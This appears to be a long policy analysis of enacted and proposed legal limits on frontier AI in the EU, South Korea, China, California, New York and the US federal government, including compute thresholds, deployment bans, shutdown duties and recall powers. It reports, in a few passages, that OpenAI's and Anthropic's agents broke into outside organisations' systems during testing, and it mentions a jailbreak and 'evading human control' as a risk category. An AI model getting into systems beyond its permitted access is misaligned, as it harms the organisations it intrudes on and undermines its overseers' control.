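The law refers to capabilities, but it is not a capability red line, because a developer with good enough safeguards can still sell a system that has the capability. The European Union's official explanation of the ban lists safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. These must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. According to the same explanation, the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical ability.

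Legislators could reuse this wording for other dangers. If they replaced the intimate images with instructions for making a pathogen, the provision would ban the release of models that lack adequate protection against helping with biological weapons. Article 5 contains no such ban, although the Act requires the EU to keep the list of prohibited practices under review.

### The 10^25 FLOP presumption

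Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer may train a model above this threshold but must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through secondary legislation, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Changing the number would not turn the threshold into a cap on compute.

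The duties are heavier than California's, though. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. A developer that released the biological-weapons model without protection, on its chief executive's approval alone, would probably breach Article 55 by failing to mitigate the risk, even if it had complied with SB 53.

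The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Commission, and eventually the EU's courts, would have to decide that for each model. Article 55 is therefore closer to the deployment ban that New York dropped than to a red line.

### How the Commission can remove a model

*Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission make certain requests of a developer "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the developer to meet its basic obligations, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also aims to take existing copies out of use.

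A company that refuses such a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

This blocking power lets officials act against a particular model without first showing that its developer broke a promise. But it doesn't require them to act at any particular level of danger, and it covers only the EU market. A developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere, or use it to train a successor.

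The power is also new. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The 2026 amendments left Articles 51 and 93 unchanged, but they gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, more power over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office can now inspect the company's premises in the EU, and can prohibit, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the company with €20 billion in annual turnover. For now, these powers mainly help enforce the Article 5 bans and the Act's transparency rules, because the same amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems until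 December 2027 at the earliest.

### Has the Commission used these powers?

So far the AI Office has used its powers to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

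The first test came from the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into outside organisations' systems during testing. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to both companies. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It might open formal proceedings that month, but the decision could slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

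Those proceedings could end in fines. European Union rules on the procedure for fines let the Commission request measures on a model without waiting for the proceedings. But by early December the Commission had not announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93.

Other European regulators have moved faster under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The authority acted over privacy and the protection of children, not the model's capabilities, but the case suggests that European blocking powers are more than theoretical.

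### Models that have not been released

The break-ins also exposed a gap in the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But the Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pretraining run until the model is retired.

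The Commission's reading makes sense for a model the developer later sells in Europe, because nobody can mitigate the risks of training after training is over. It is harder to apply to a model a company keeps for its own researchers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. The wording of Article 93 adds to the difficulty, because a company cannot withdraw a model from the market if it never sold it.

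The Commission might get around this by requesting mitigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require a developer to restrict a model's internet access until it had fixed the safety problems. He also warned that a company could respond to a market restriction by shutting down one model and using another. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient and that the AI Office mainly lacks resources and political backing. The first formal cases may show whether the powers are sufficient, although a settlement would leave that question open.

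### How the Code of Practice tells a developer to stop

The Act's general duty to mitigate risk becomes more specific in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote its chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It gives developers of models with systemic risk a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead:

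1. The developer identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of those four, it defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
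4. It evaluates the model and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for error.
5. If the risks are acceptable, it may proceed. If they are not, it must make them acceptable before it continues to develop, release or use the model. Depending on the case, that can mean adding safeguards, holding the model back or recalling it.
6. After adding safeguards, it assesses the risks again.

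The developer must also send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in a summary of the Code.

The developer therefore chooses the tiers but has to justify them. In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had already removed key performance indicators to give companies more room in how they met the safety aims, according to a summary published by Lexis+, a legal research service.

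Suppose a developer reserves its top biology tier for models that could guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, and its new model can do so for most steps. The developer might judge the risk acceptable with ordinary filters. A more cautious company could set its tier lower and hold back a model with the same ability. Both could comply with the Code, provided the AI Office accepted their reasoning.

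The Code combines a self-set limit with a compulsory stopping rule. A company that follows it must set a measurable criterion and stop if its model fails it, which SB 53 does not require. The company can revise the criterion, as it can in California, but must give the AI Office the new framework within five business days. If the new version is weaker, the AI Office could argue that it no longer satisfies the Act.

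Signing the Code is voluntary. *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, written by the people who led the drafting, describes the chapter as a way of complying with the Act's obligations for the most advanced models. A company that does not sign has the same obligations under Article 55 and must show by other means that it meets them. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignored its own stopping rule would lose its simplest evidence of compliance, and the Commission could fine it for breaching the underlying duty.

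The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The 2026 amendments replaced that paragraph, and the Commission's role is now only to monitor codes and publish its view of whether they are adequate. This removed the most direct way to impose the Code's stopping rule on companies that had not signed.

Most leading Western developers signed. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the stopping rule, and Meta refused to sign.

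### South Korea and other national laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same as the American state laws, and adds conditions about how advanced a system is and how serious its effects could be. Developers of qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

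The science minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. This power to block is limited because the order has to concern a breach of the law, and a developer that had assessed a dangerous capability and taken some steps to manage it might not have committed one. A company that ignored the order would face a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law has no list of banned practices like the EU's.

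Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, is milder still. It promotes AI research and use and lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but it contains no fines. Kazakhstan and Vietnam have each enacted a general AI law since late 2025. Both laws forbid certain practices, such as using AI to manipulate people, but neither sets a compute cap.

### China's review before release

China gives officials more control over releases than the EU does. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators review chatbots before launch and can block a release by withholding approval. They can also order a company to suspend a service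 that breaks the rules.

The review mostly concerns a model's output. In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee asks developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.

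A percentage like this is a government-set standard, which the American state laws lack. But it measures how a model answers, so a developer can pass by training the model to refuse, and the model could still be dangerously good at breaking into computer networks. The interim measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they place no limit on training or internal use.

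The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which government-backed bodies published in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI and that AI could spread knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had gone further in July 2025, with a framework that defines "red lines" for intolerable risks. Both documents are guidance, so a company would not break the law by crossing one of those lines.

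### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the one treaty that mentions moratoria and bans, but it does not impose any. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

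Article 16 of the convention requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment honestly and decides it needs no ban has fully complied. Any ban it did adopt under the article would apply to a use of AI rather than a level of compute or capability. The convention also excludes activities that protect national security, and most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use.

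Campaigners can still use this duty as a legal basis for asking a government which uses of AI it has considered banning and why it decided not to. But the duty would not oblige that government to consider a limit on training compute.

### Which limits exist

The table sorts the foreign rules by type.

| Type of limit | Does an enacted rule outside the US contain one? | Closest example | How far it goes |
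|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | No | The EU's 10^25 FLOP and South Korea's 10^26 FLOP | Both figures trigger duties, and neither forbids a training run |
| Capability red line | No | The EU's 2026 ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images | A general-purpose system with adequate safeguards stays lawful |
| Forbidden use | Yes | The original list in Article 5 of the AI Act | Binding, but it does not cover help with weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication |
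| Blocking power | Yes | Article 93 of the AI Act; China's review before release | The Commission had not used Article 93 to remove a model by early December 2026, and China's review mostly concerns content |

The AI laws of the EU, South Korea, China and Japan contain no compute caps or capability red lines, and neither do the newer general AI laws in Kazakhstan and Vietnam. A smaller country might have an obscure rule that sets such a limit, but it would bind few or none of the companies that train frontier models.

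No major jurisdiction has set a cap on training compute in advance, or named a dangerous capability that no model may have regardless of its safeguards. In that sense, no enacted law sets a hard limit on frontier AI. Hard limits do exist if the term includes bans on particular uses, which the EU has had since 2025, or an official's power to keep a particular model off the market, which exists in both the EU and China. The United States used export controls to similar effect in June 2026.

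## Why did legislators choose disclosure over limits?

Legislators in two American states did pass limits. California's legislature in August 2024 and New York's in June 2025 approved bills that banned the release of any frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's only after lawmakers agreed to heavy amendments that removed the ban. Both states ended up with disclosure laws. Neither bill contained a compute cap, for largely separate reasons.

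### The ban California passed in 2024

Scott Wiener also wrote SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

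The ban would also have covered internal use. A developer could have trained and tested a dangerous model, but its own engineers could not have used it in their work. None of the three existing state laws forbids such use. SB 1047 was still a deployment ban and not a capability red line, because safeguards counted in a developer's favour. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, and how both compared with those of similar developers.

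Before training began, the developer also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Companies that rented out computing clusters had to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work. This rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed used earlier for the MIRI draft.

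SB 1047's penalties were much heavier than SB 53's. A developer whose violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a training run costing $490 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the maximum fines would be $49 million and $147 million. The attorney general could also ask a judge to order the developer to stop.

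Even SB 1047 was a compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed a version in June that would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before a model's release, starting in 2028. That version would also have let the attorney general ask a court to have a model's weights deleted. By August, the bill instead required an annual audit, which a developer did not have to pass before releasing a model, and no longer mentioned deletion.

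The committee supported SB 1047, the strictest state bill, and thought critics had misunderstood it. Its analysis explained that the bill created no licensing system and "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". But the committee openly defended the bill's ban on release in extreme cases, calling it the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

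Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after what Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, calls staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The governor's explanation, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), contains three main objections:

- The bill selected models by their cost and compute, although smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. This could give the public a false sense of security.
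- It ignored how people used a model, so it applied strict standards even to basic functions and did not single out high-risk settings.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom did not object to the release ban or the shutdown duty by name. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

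A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by compute, at the same 10^26 threshold, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. Where people use a model matters no more under SB 53 than it did under SB 1047. Of the three objections, only the one about evidence clearly distinguishes the bill he vetoed from the one he signed.

In Newsom's defense, a crude threshold does less damage when crossing it means publishing a report than when it exposes a company to a ban and a $49 million fine. He could consistently have accepted the same flaw in a milder law. If so, the weight of the bill's duties was a bigger obstacle than the way it selected models.

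### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The resulting working group, led by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, published its report in June 2025.

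*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the same Assembly committee, quotes the report at length. The experts wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. They favoured transparency because AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models. As a warning, they cited the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. They also recommended harmful-incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment.

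SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to put this advice into law. Neither the July nor the September version banned dangerous releases, but the July version kept traces of the old prohibitions as disclosure requirements. A developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasoning. It would also have had to disclose whether it could shut the model down, though the bill no longer required it to have that ability. The September version dropped both requirements.

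| | SB 1047, passed in August 2024 | SB 53 as the committee amended it in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable or catastrophic risk | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must explain why it went ahead | Allowed unless the developer's own framework rules it out |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No duty |
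| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, where a violation causes or threatens harm | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The committee approved the July version by 10 votes to 0. Less than two months later, the bill came back much weaker. The committee's September analysis, again titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns".

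Besides the changes in the table, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, companies would send the state confidential summaries. The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covered.

One of the 13 changes narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Under the July text, losing control of a model was reportable if it caused injury, property damage or financial loss. The September text kept only death and bodily injury. The earlier wording might have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, depending on what a court accepted as damage. SB 1047 would probably have covered it more easily, since its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked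 for, if this increased the risk of critical harm.

### New York's eight-day ban

In a single sentence, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as both houses passed it in June, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention. As in SB 1047, "deploy" included most internal use. The attorney general could seek a court order and fines of $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations.

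According to MultiState, a New York governor can use a chapter amendment to agree on changes to a passed bill with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. Governor Hochul did this with the state's frontier AI bill, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that her signature was conditional on such an agreement. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

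The text Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 still contained the ban, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists among the provisions enacted that day. Lawmakers introduced the agreed replacement on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a post the firm later updated. The Assembly passed the replacement on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

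New York's deployment ban appears to have been in force, on paper, from 19 to 27 March 2026, though summaries of this history can give the impression that the state removed it before it applied. The original act took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March, the date that the law firm Alston & Bird also gives. The amendment, which moved the starting date to January 2027, became law eight days later. Everyone involved knew the ban was about to disappear, so those eight days are no evidence of how such a ban would work.

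The amendment also removed the attorney general's express power under the act to seek a court order against a violation, leaving only fines. The legislature modeled the law on existing industry practice. In its new findings, it described safety frameworks as something the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and said the law aimed to make disclosure "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

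### What the bills that passed have in common

In the CSIS study, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compare nine frameworks up to June 2026. Six are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a model for legislation that Anthropic published while the states were debating their bills.

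All nine regulatory frameworks require developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. They differ on other measures, especially outside evaluation. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Caroli and Mehta conclude that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

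The conclusion fits the facts, though the sample is small. SB 1047 is the only one of the six state bills that failed outright, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending. Much of the evidence comes from earlier drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which lost their strictest provisions before becoming law. Illinois is a partial exception. It required outside audits after California and New York had both dropped them, so industry opposition does not always prevail.

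The choice of frameworks also affects the result. Two of the nine came from companies, as promises or as a proposal, so the list of elements common to all nine could include only what companies had already accepted.

"Mirroring industry practice" is also only a partial explanation for why legislators chose disclosure. The companies' Seoul promises included withholding models whose risks they could not control, and legislators could have copied that promise too.

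### Was the evidence too thin for a ban?

Newsom's third objection and Hochul's complaint about specificity both suggest that nobody could yet say precisely which models were too dangerous to release. Testers can disagree widely about what counts as a dangerous ability, and estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are unreliable, as the earlier discussion of red lines showed. A developer facing a ban on "unreasonable risk" would have had no numerical threshold to confirm that its release was lawful.

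But neither ban required an agreed number. Courts routinely decide whether a driver or manufacturer took an unreasonable risk, usually by comparing their conduct with what a careful person would have done. SB 1047 gave judges a list of things to compare. If Hochul's concern was vagueness, the legislature could have added a similar list to the RAISE Act or had a state agency write one. Instead, it deleted the ban. The lack of measurements explains well why nobody wrote an exact capability limit, but it doesn't explain as well why the states gave up a flexible standard.

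A related explanation is that officials wanted to gather evidence through disclosure first. The California experts' advice and the findings in New York's amended law support this. Anthropic made the same case in its letter to the committee, praising SB 53 for applying the working group's "trust but verify" principle.

The changes to SB 53 test this explanation. If legislators mainly wanted evidence, they should have protected the provisions that would have produced it, including audits, published assessments of internal use, reporting of stolen weights and the duty to explain a risky release. All four were in the July bill, but by September they had been removed or cut back. Without audits, the state has few ways to verify what developers disclose.

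Opponents had one respectable argument for some of these cuts. Detailed reports on a model's weaknesses could help criminals or foreign spies, and the experts themselves had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. That could justify keeping the assessments of internal use confidential. It does not explain dropping audits, since auditors can be bound to secrecy. Nor does it explain counting a theft of model weights only if someone is hurt.

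The belief that disclosure should come first therefore explains the general design of SB 53 better than it explains the bill's final contents. The experts' advice cannot explain Newsom's veto, because they reported nine months after it. He chose to ask for evidence before he knew what they would recommend.

### What the companies asked for

More than 50 organisations, including unions, child-safety groups and AI safety nonprofits, registered support for SB 53. Nine groups, nearly all of them business or technology associations, opposed the bill or demanded amendments, and they won most of the changes. Some of the nine had initially wanted much less regulation than disclosure rules, so the final law was a compromise for them too.

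Even after the September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected in their letter that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations without punishment, and saw no need for the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Newsom signed the bill with the $1 million fine and the summaries still in it.

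The industry associations also argued that the law should cover small developers of powerful models, and quoted the expert report's warning against thresholds based on company size. This was an odd request from an industry lobby. The associations may have been sincere, since their larger members would prefer their rivals to bear the same costs, but wider coverage would also have given startups a reason to join the opposition.

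Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on SB 53's list of supporters. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and noted that it and several competitors already followed most of the requirements. It warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The argument was sound but limited, because SB 53 set a minimum only for disclosure. Five months later, Anthropic dropped its own firm promise to pause, citing competitors who would not pause.

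The evidence that company pressure weakened the disclosure law is strong, because a legislative committee said so in an official document at the time and listed the concessions. The evidence about the deployment bans is less direct. OpenAI and the trade associations opposed SB 1047, and Newsom then vetoed it, but he did not say that he was responding to them. CSIS says only that legislators "likely" dropped deployment bans in general because of industry opposition and a concern that they were too prescriptive.

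Those two causes are hard to separate because companies themselves made the argument about prescriptiveness. A governor persuaded by a good argument might sign the same bill as one giving way to a powerful industry. Later events do not settle the question either. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, two years after he had vetoed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry one out. This looks like a response to new evidence from that summer's break-ins. But OpenAI had asked California in August to toughen SB 53, so a stronger law had also become politically easier to support.

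Company opposition still seems the best single explanation for why the bans did not become law. It explains the veto, the direction of nearly every later amendment, and the survival of the duties that companies already met. Doubts about measurement probably made the opposition more persuasive and gave both governors a reason they could defend in public. Without those doubts, a governor would have had to explain why a company should be free to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing hundreds of people.

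### Losing companies, Washington and China

Three other motives come up often in debates about AI regulation, but the evidence that they decided these two cases is thin.

States might fear that AI companies will leave. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation, but he did not say that any company had threatened to move. Moving out of New York would not have been enough to escape the RAISE Act's ban, because the act applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in the state. A company would also have had to give up its New York customers.

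Fear that Washington would override state law explains California's choice poorly. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The explanation fits New York somewhat better. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered a campaign against burdensome state AI laws, including lawsuits and possible cuts to federal funding, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Aligning the act with California's law would have made it look less like part of a patchwork of state laws. However, Hochul had to act by the end of the year, so the timing is weak evidence. She could also have vetoed the bill if she was mainly afraid of Washington.

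Newsom's veto message did not mention competition with China, a standard argument in Washington against AI regulation. In the state debates, China came up mostly as a reason to cover more developers. The original RAISE Act applied to some cheaper models trained by distillation from a frontier model, and Caroli and Mehta think DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese model from January 2025, prompted that clause. The California trade associations also cited DeepSeek when they asked for a law that covered small companies. Competition with China explains federal policy much better than it explains either governor's decision, though it may have made legislators cautious in ways they did not write down.

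### Why caps were hardly proposed

Companies never had to defeat a compute cap, so none of this explains why the laws lack one. Caroli and Mehta describe no cap in any of the six state bills. Under the early proposals, national governments would act first and then negotiate a treaty, and MIRI did not publish its detailed draft until November 2025, after both legislatures had voted.

A compute cap is also a poor fit for state law. A ban on dangerous releases can apply wherever a product has customers, as New York's did, but a company can avoid a state's cap on training by moving the work to a data centre in another state, with little effect on its sales. California could have banned the sale of models trained above the cap, but it would then have needed to check training runs all over the world. Of these bills, SB 1047 came closest to that kind of oversight, with rules on customer records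 and shutdown procedures for computing clusters. State bills introduced after its veto put no duties on companies that rent out compute.

Choosing the level of a compute cap would have been another problem. A state cap at the 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and MIRI proposed would have outlawed further training of models far smaller than the ones the state's residents were already using. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would have stopped no publicly known training run. Newsom objected even to using compute to choose which models to regulate, and a cap would have relied on it entirely.

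Legislators may also have left caps out because they expected companies to defeat any they proposed. In 2024 the committee was eager to deny that SB 1047 was a cap, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought a cap would be politically damaging. Industry influence could therefore have mattered indirectly here too, but the practical objections would probably have been enough to keep caps out without it.

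Capability red lines would have been somewhat easier to write. The July 2025 version of SB 53 listed four "dangerous capabilities": giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with little human involvement, and evading human control. The list resembles the Beijing scientists' list, and a legislator could have turned it into a prohibition by changing a few words. But that prohibition would have been far too broad. Almost any model that can write code can assist in a cyberattack, so a literal ban would have covered most chatbots on the market. In a disclosure law, the same loose definition only meant that companies had more to report.

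## Can the US government stop a model now, and what would the bills in Congress change?

The federal government can already keep a model from the public, and it did so in June 2026. Officials used export controls, which are meant to stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching other countries. No federal statute defines how dangerous a model must be before officials may block it. Three proposals in Congress would create a power specifically for blocking models, and a fourth would ban a class of AI systems.

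### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

Under the procedure Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the national security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The government can examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

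The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It could not lawfully have created one. Just Security, a legal website, points out that the order relies on no statute and that courts would quickly stop a permit system that lacked one. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them but cannot create new duties for companies. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made this limit harder to get around, because agencies now need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

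The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so developers who cannot read it do not know what their next model has to pass. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company that takes part can still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

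### How export controls removed two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because an online service can't easily check each user's citizenship. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

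The department's power came from the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). According to an essay on executive power for the Harvard Law Review blog, this theory fits chatbots poorly because the controlled information would be in the model's answers, which don't exist until somebody asks for them. A foreigner with an account therefore has only potential access, which the department's export bureau has said is not a release.

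The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. But the entry that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, about a year before Commerce might have used it.

No published standard explained the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. They apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The classified benchmark was very unlikely to be ready, since the president had ordered it only ten days earlier.

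Without a standard, outsiders also could not easily tell whether the action was a safety decision or a punishment, because the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

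### Does the United States now license models?

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI limited access at the White House's request, after consulting the president's science office and the National Cyber Director's office. Sam Altman called this "bad news". In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

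Adam Conner, who wrote both the think tank's article and the one for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description fits GPT-5.6, since OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to wait, and the wide release followed their approval. OpenAI formally agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Still, two cases are little evidence of a system. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* uses a looser term for the same practice of intervening company by company without written rules.

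*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028.

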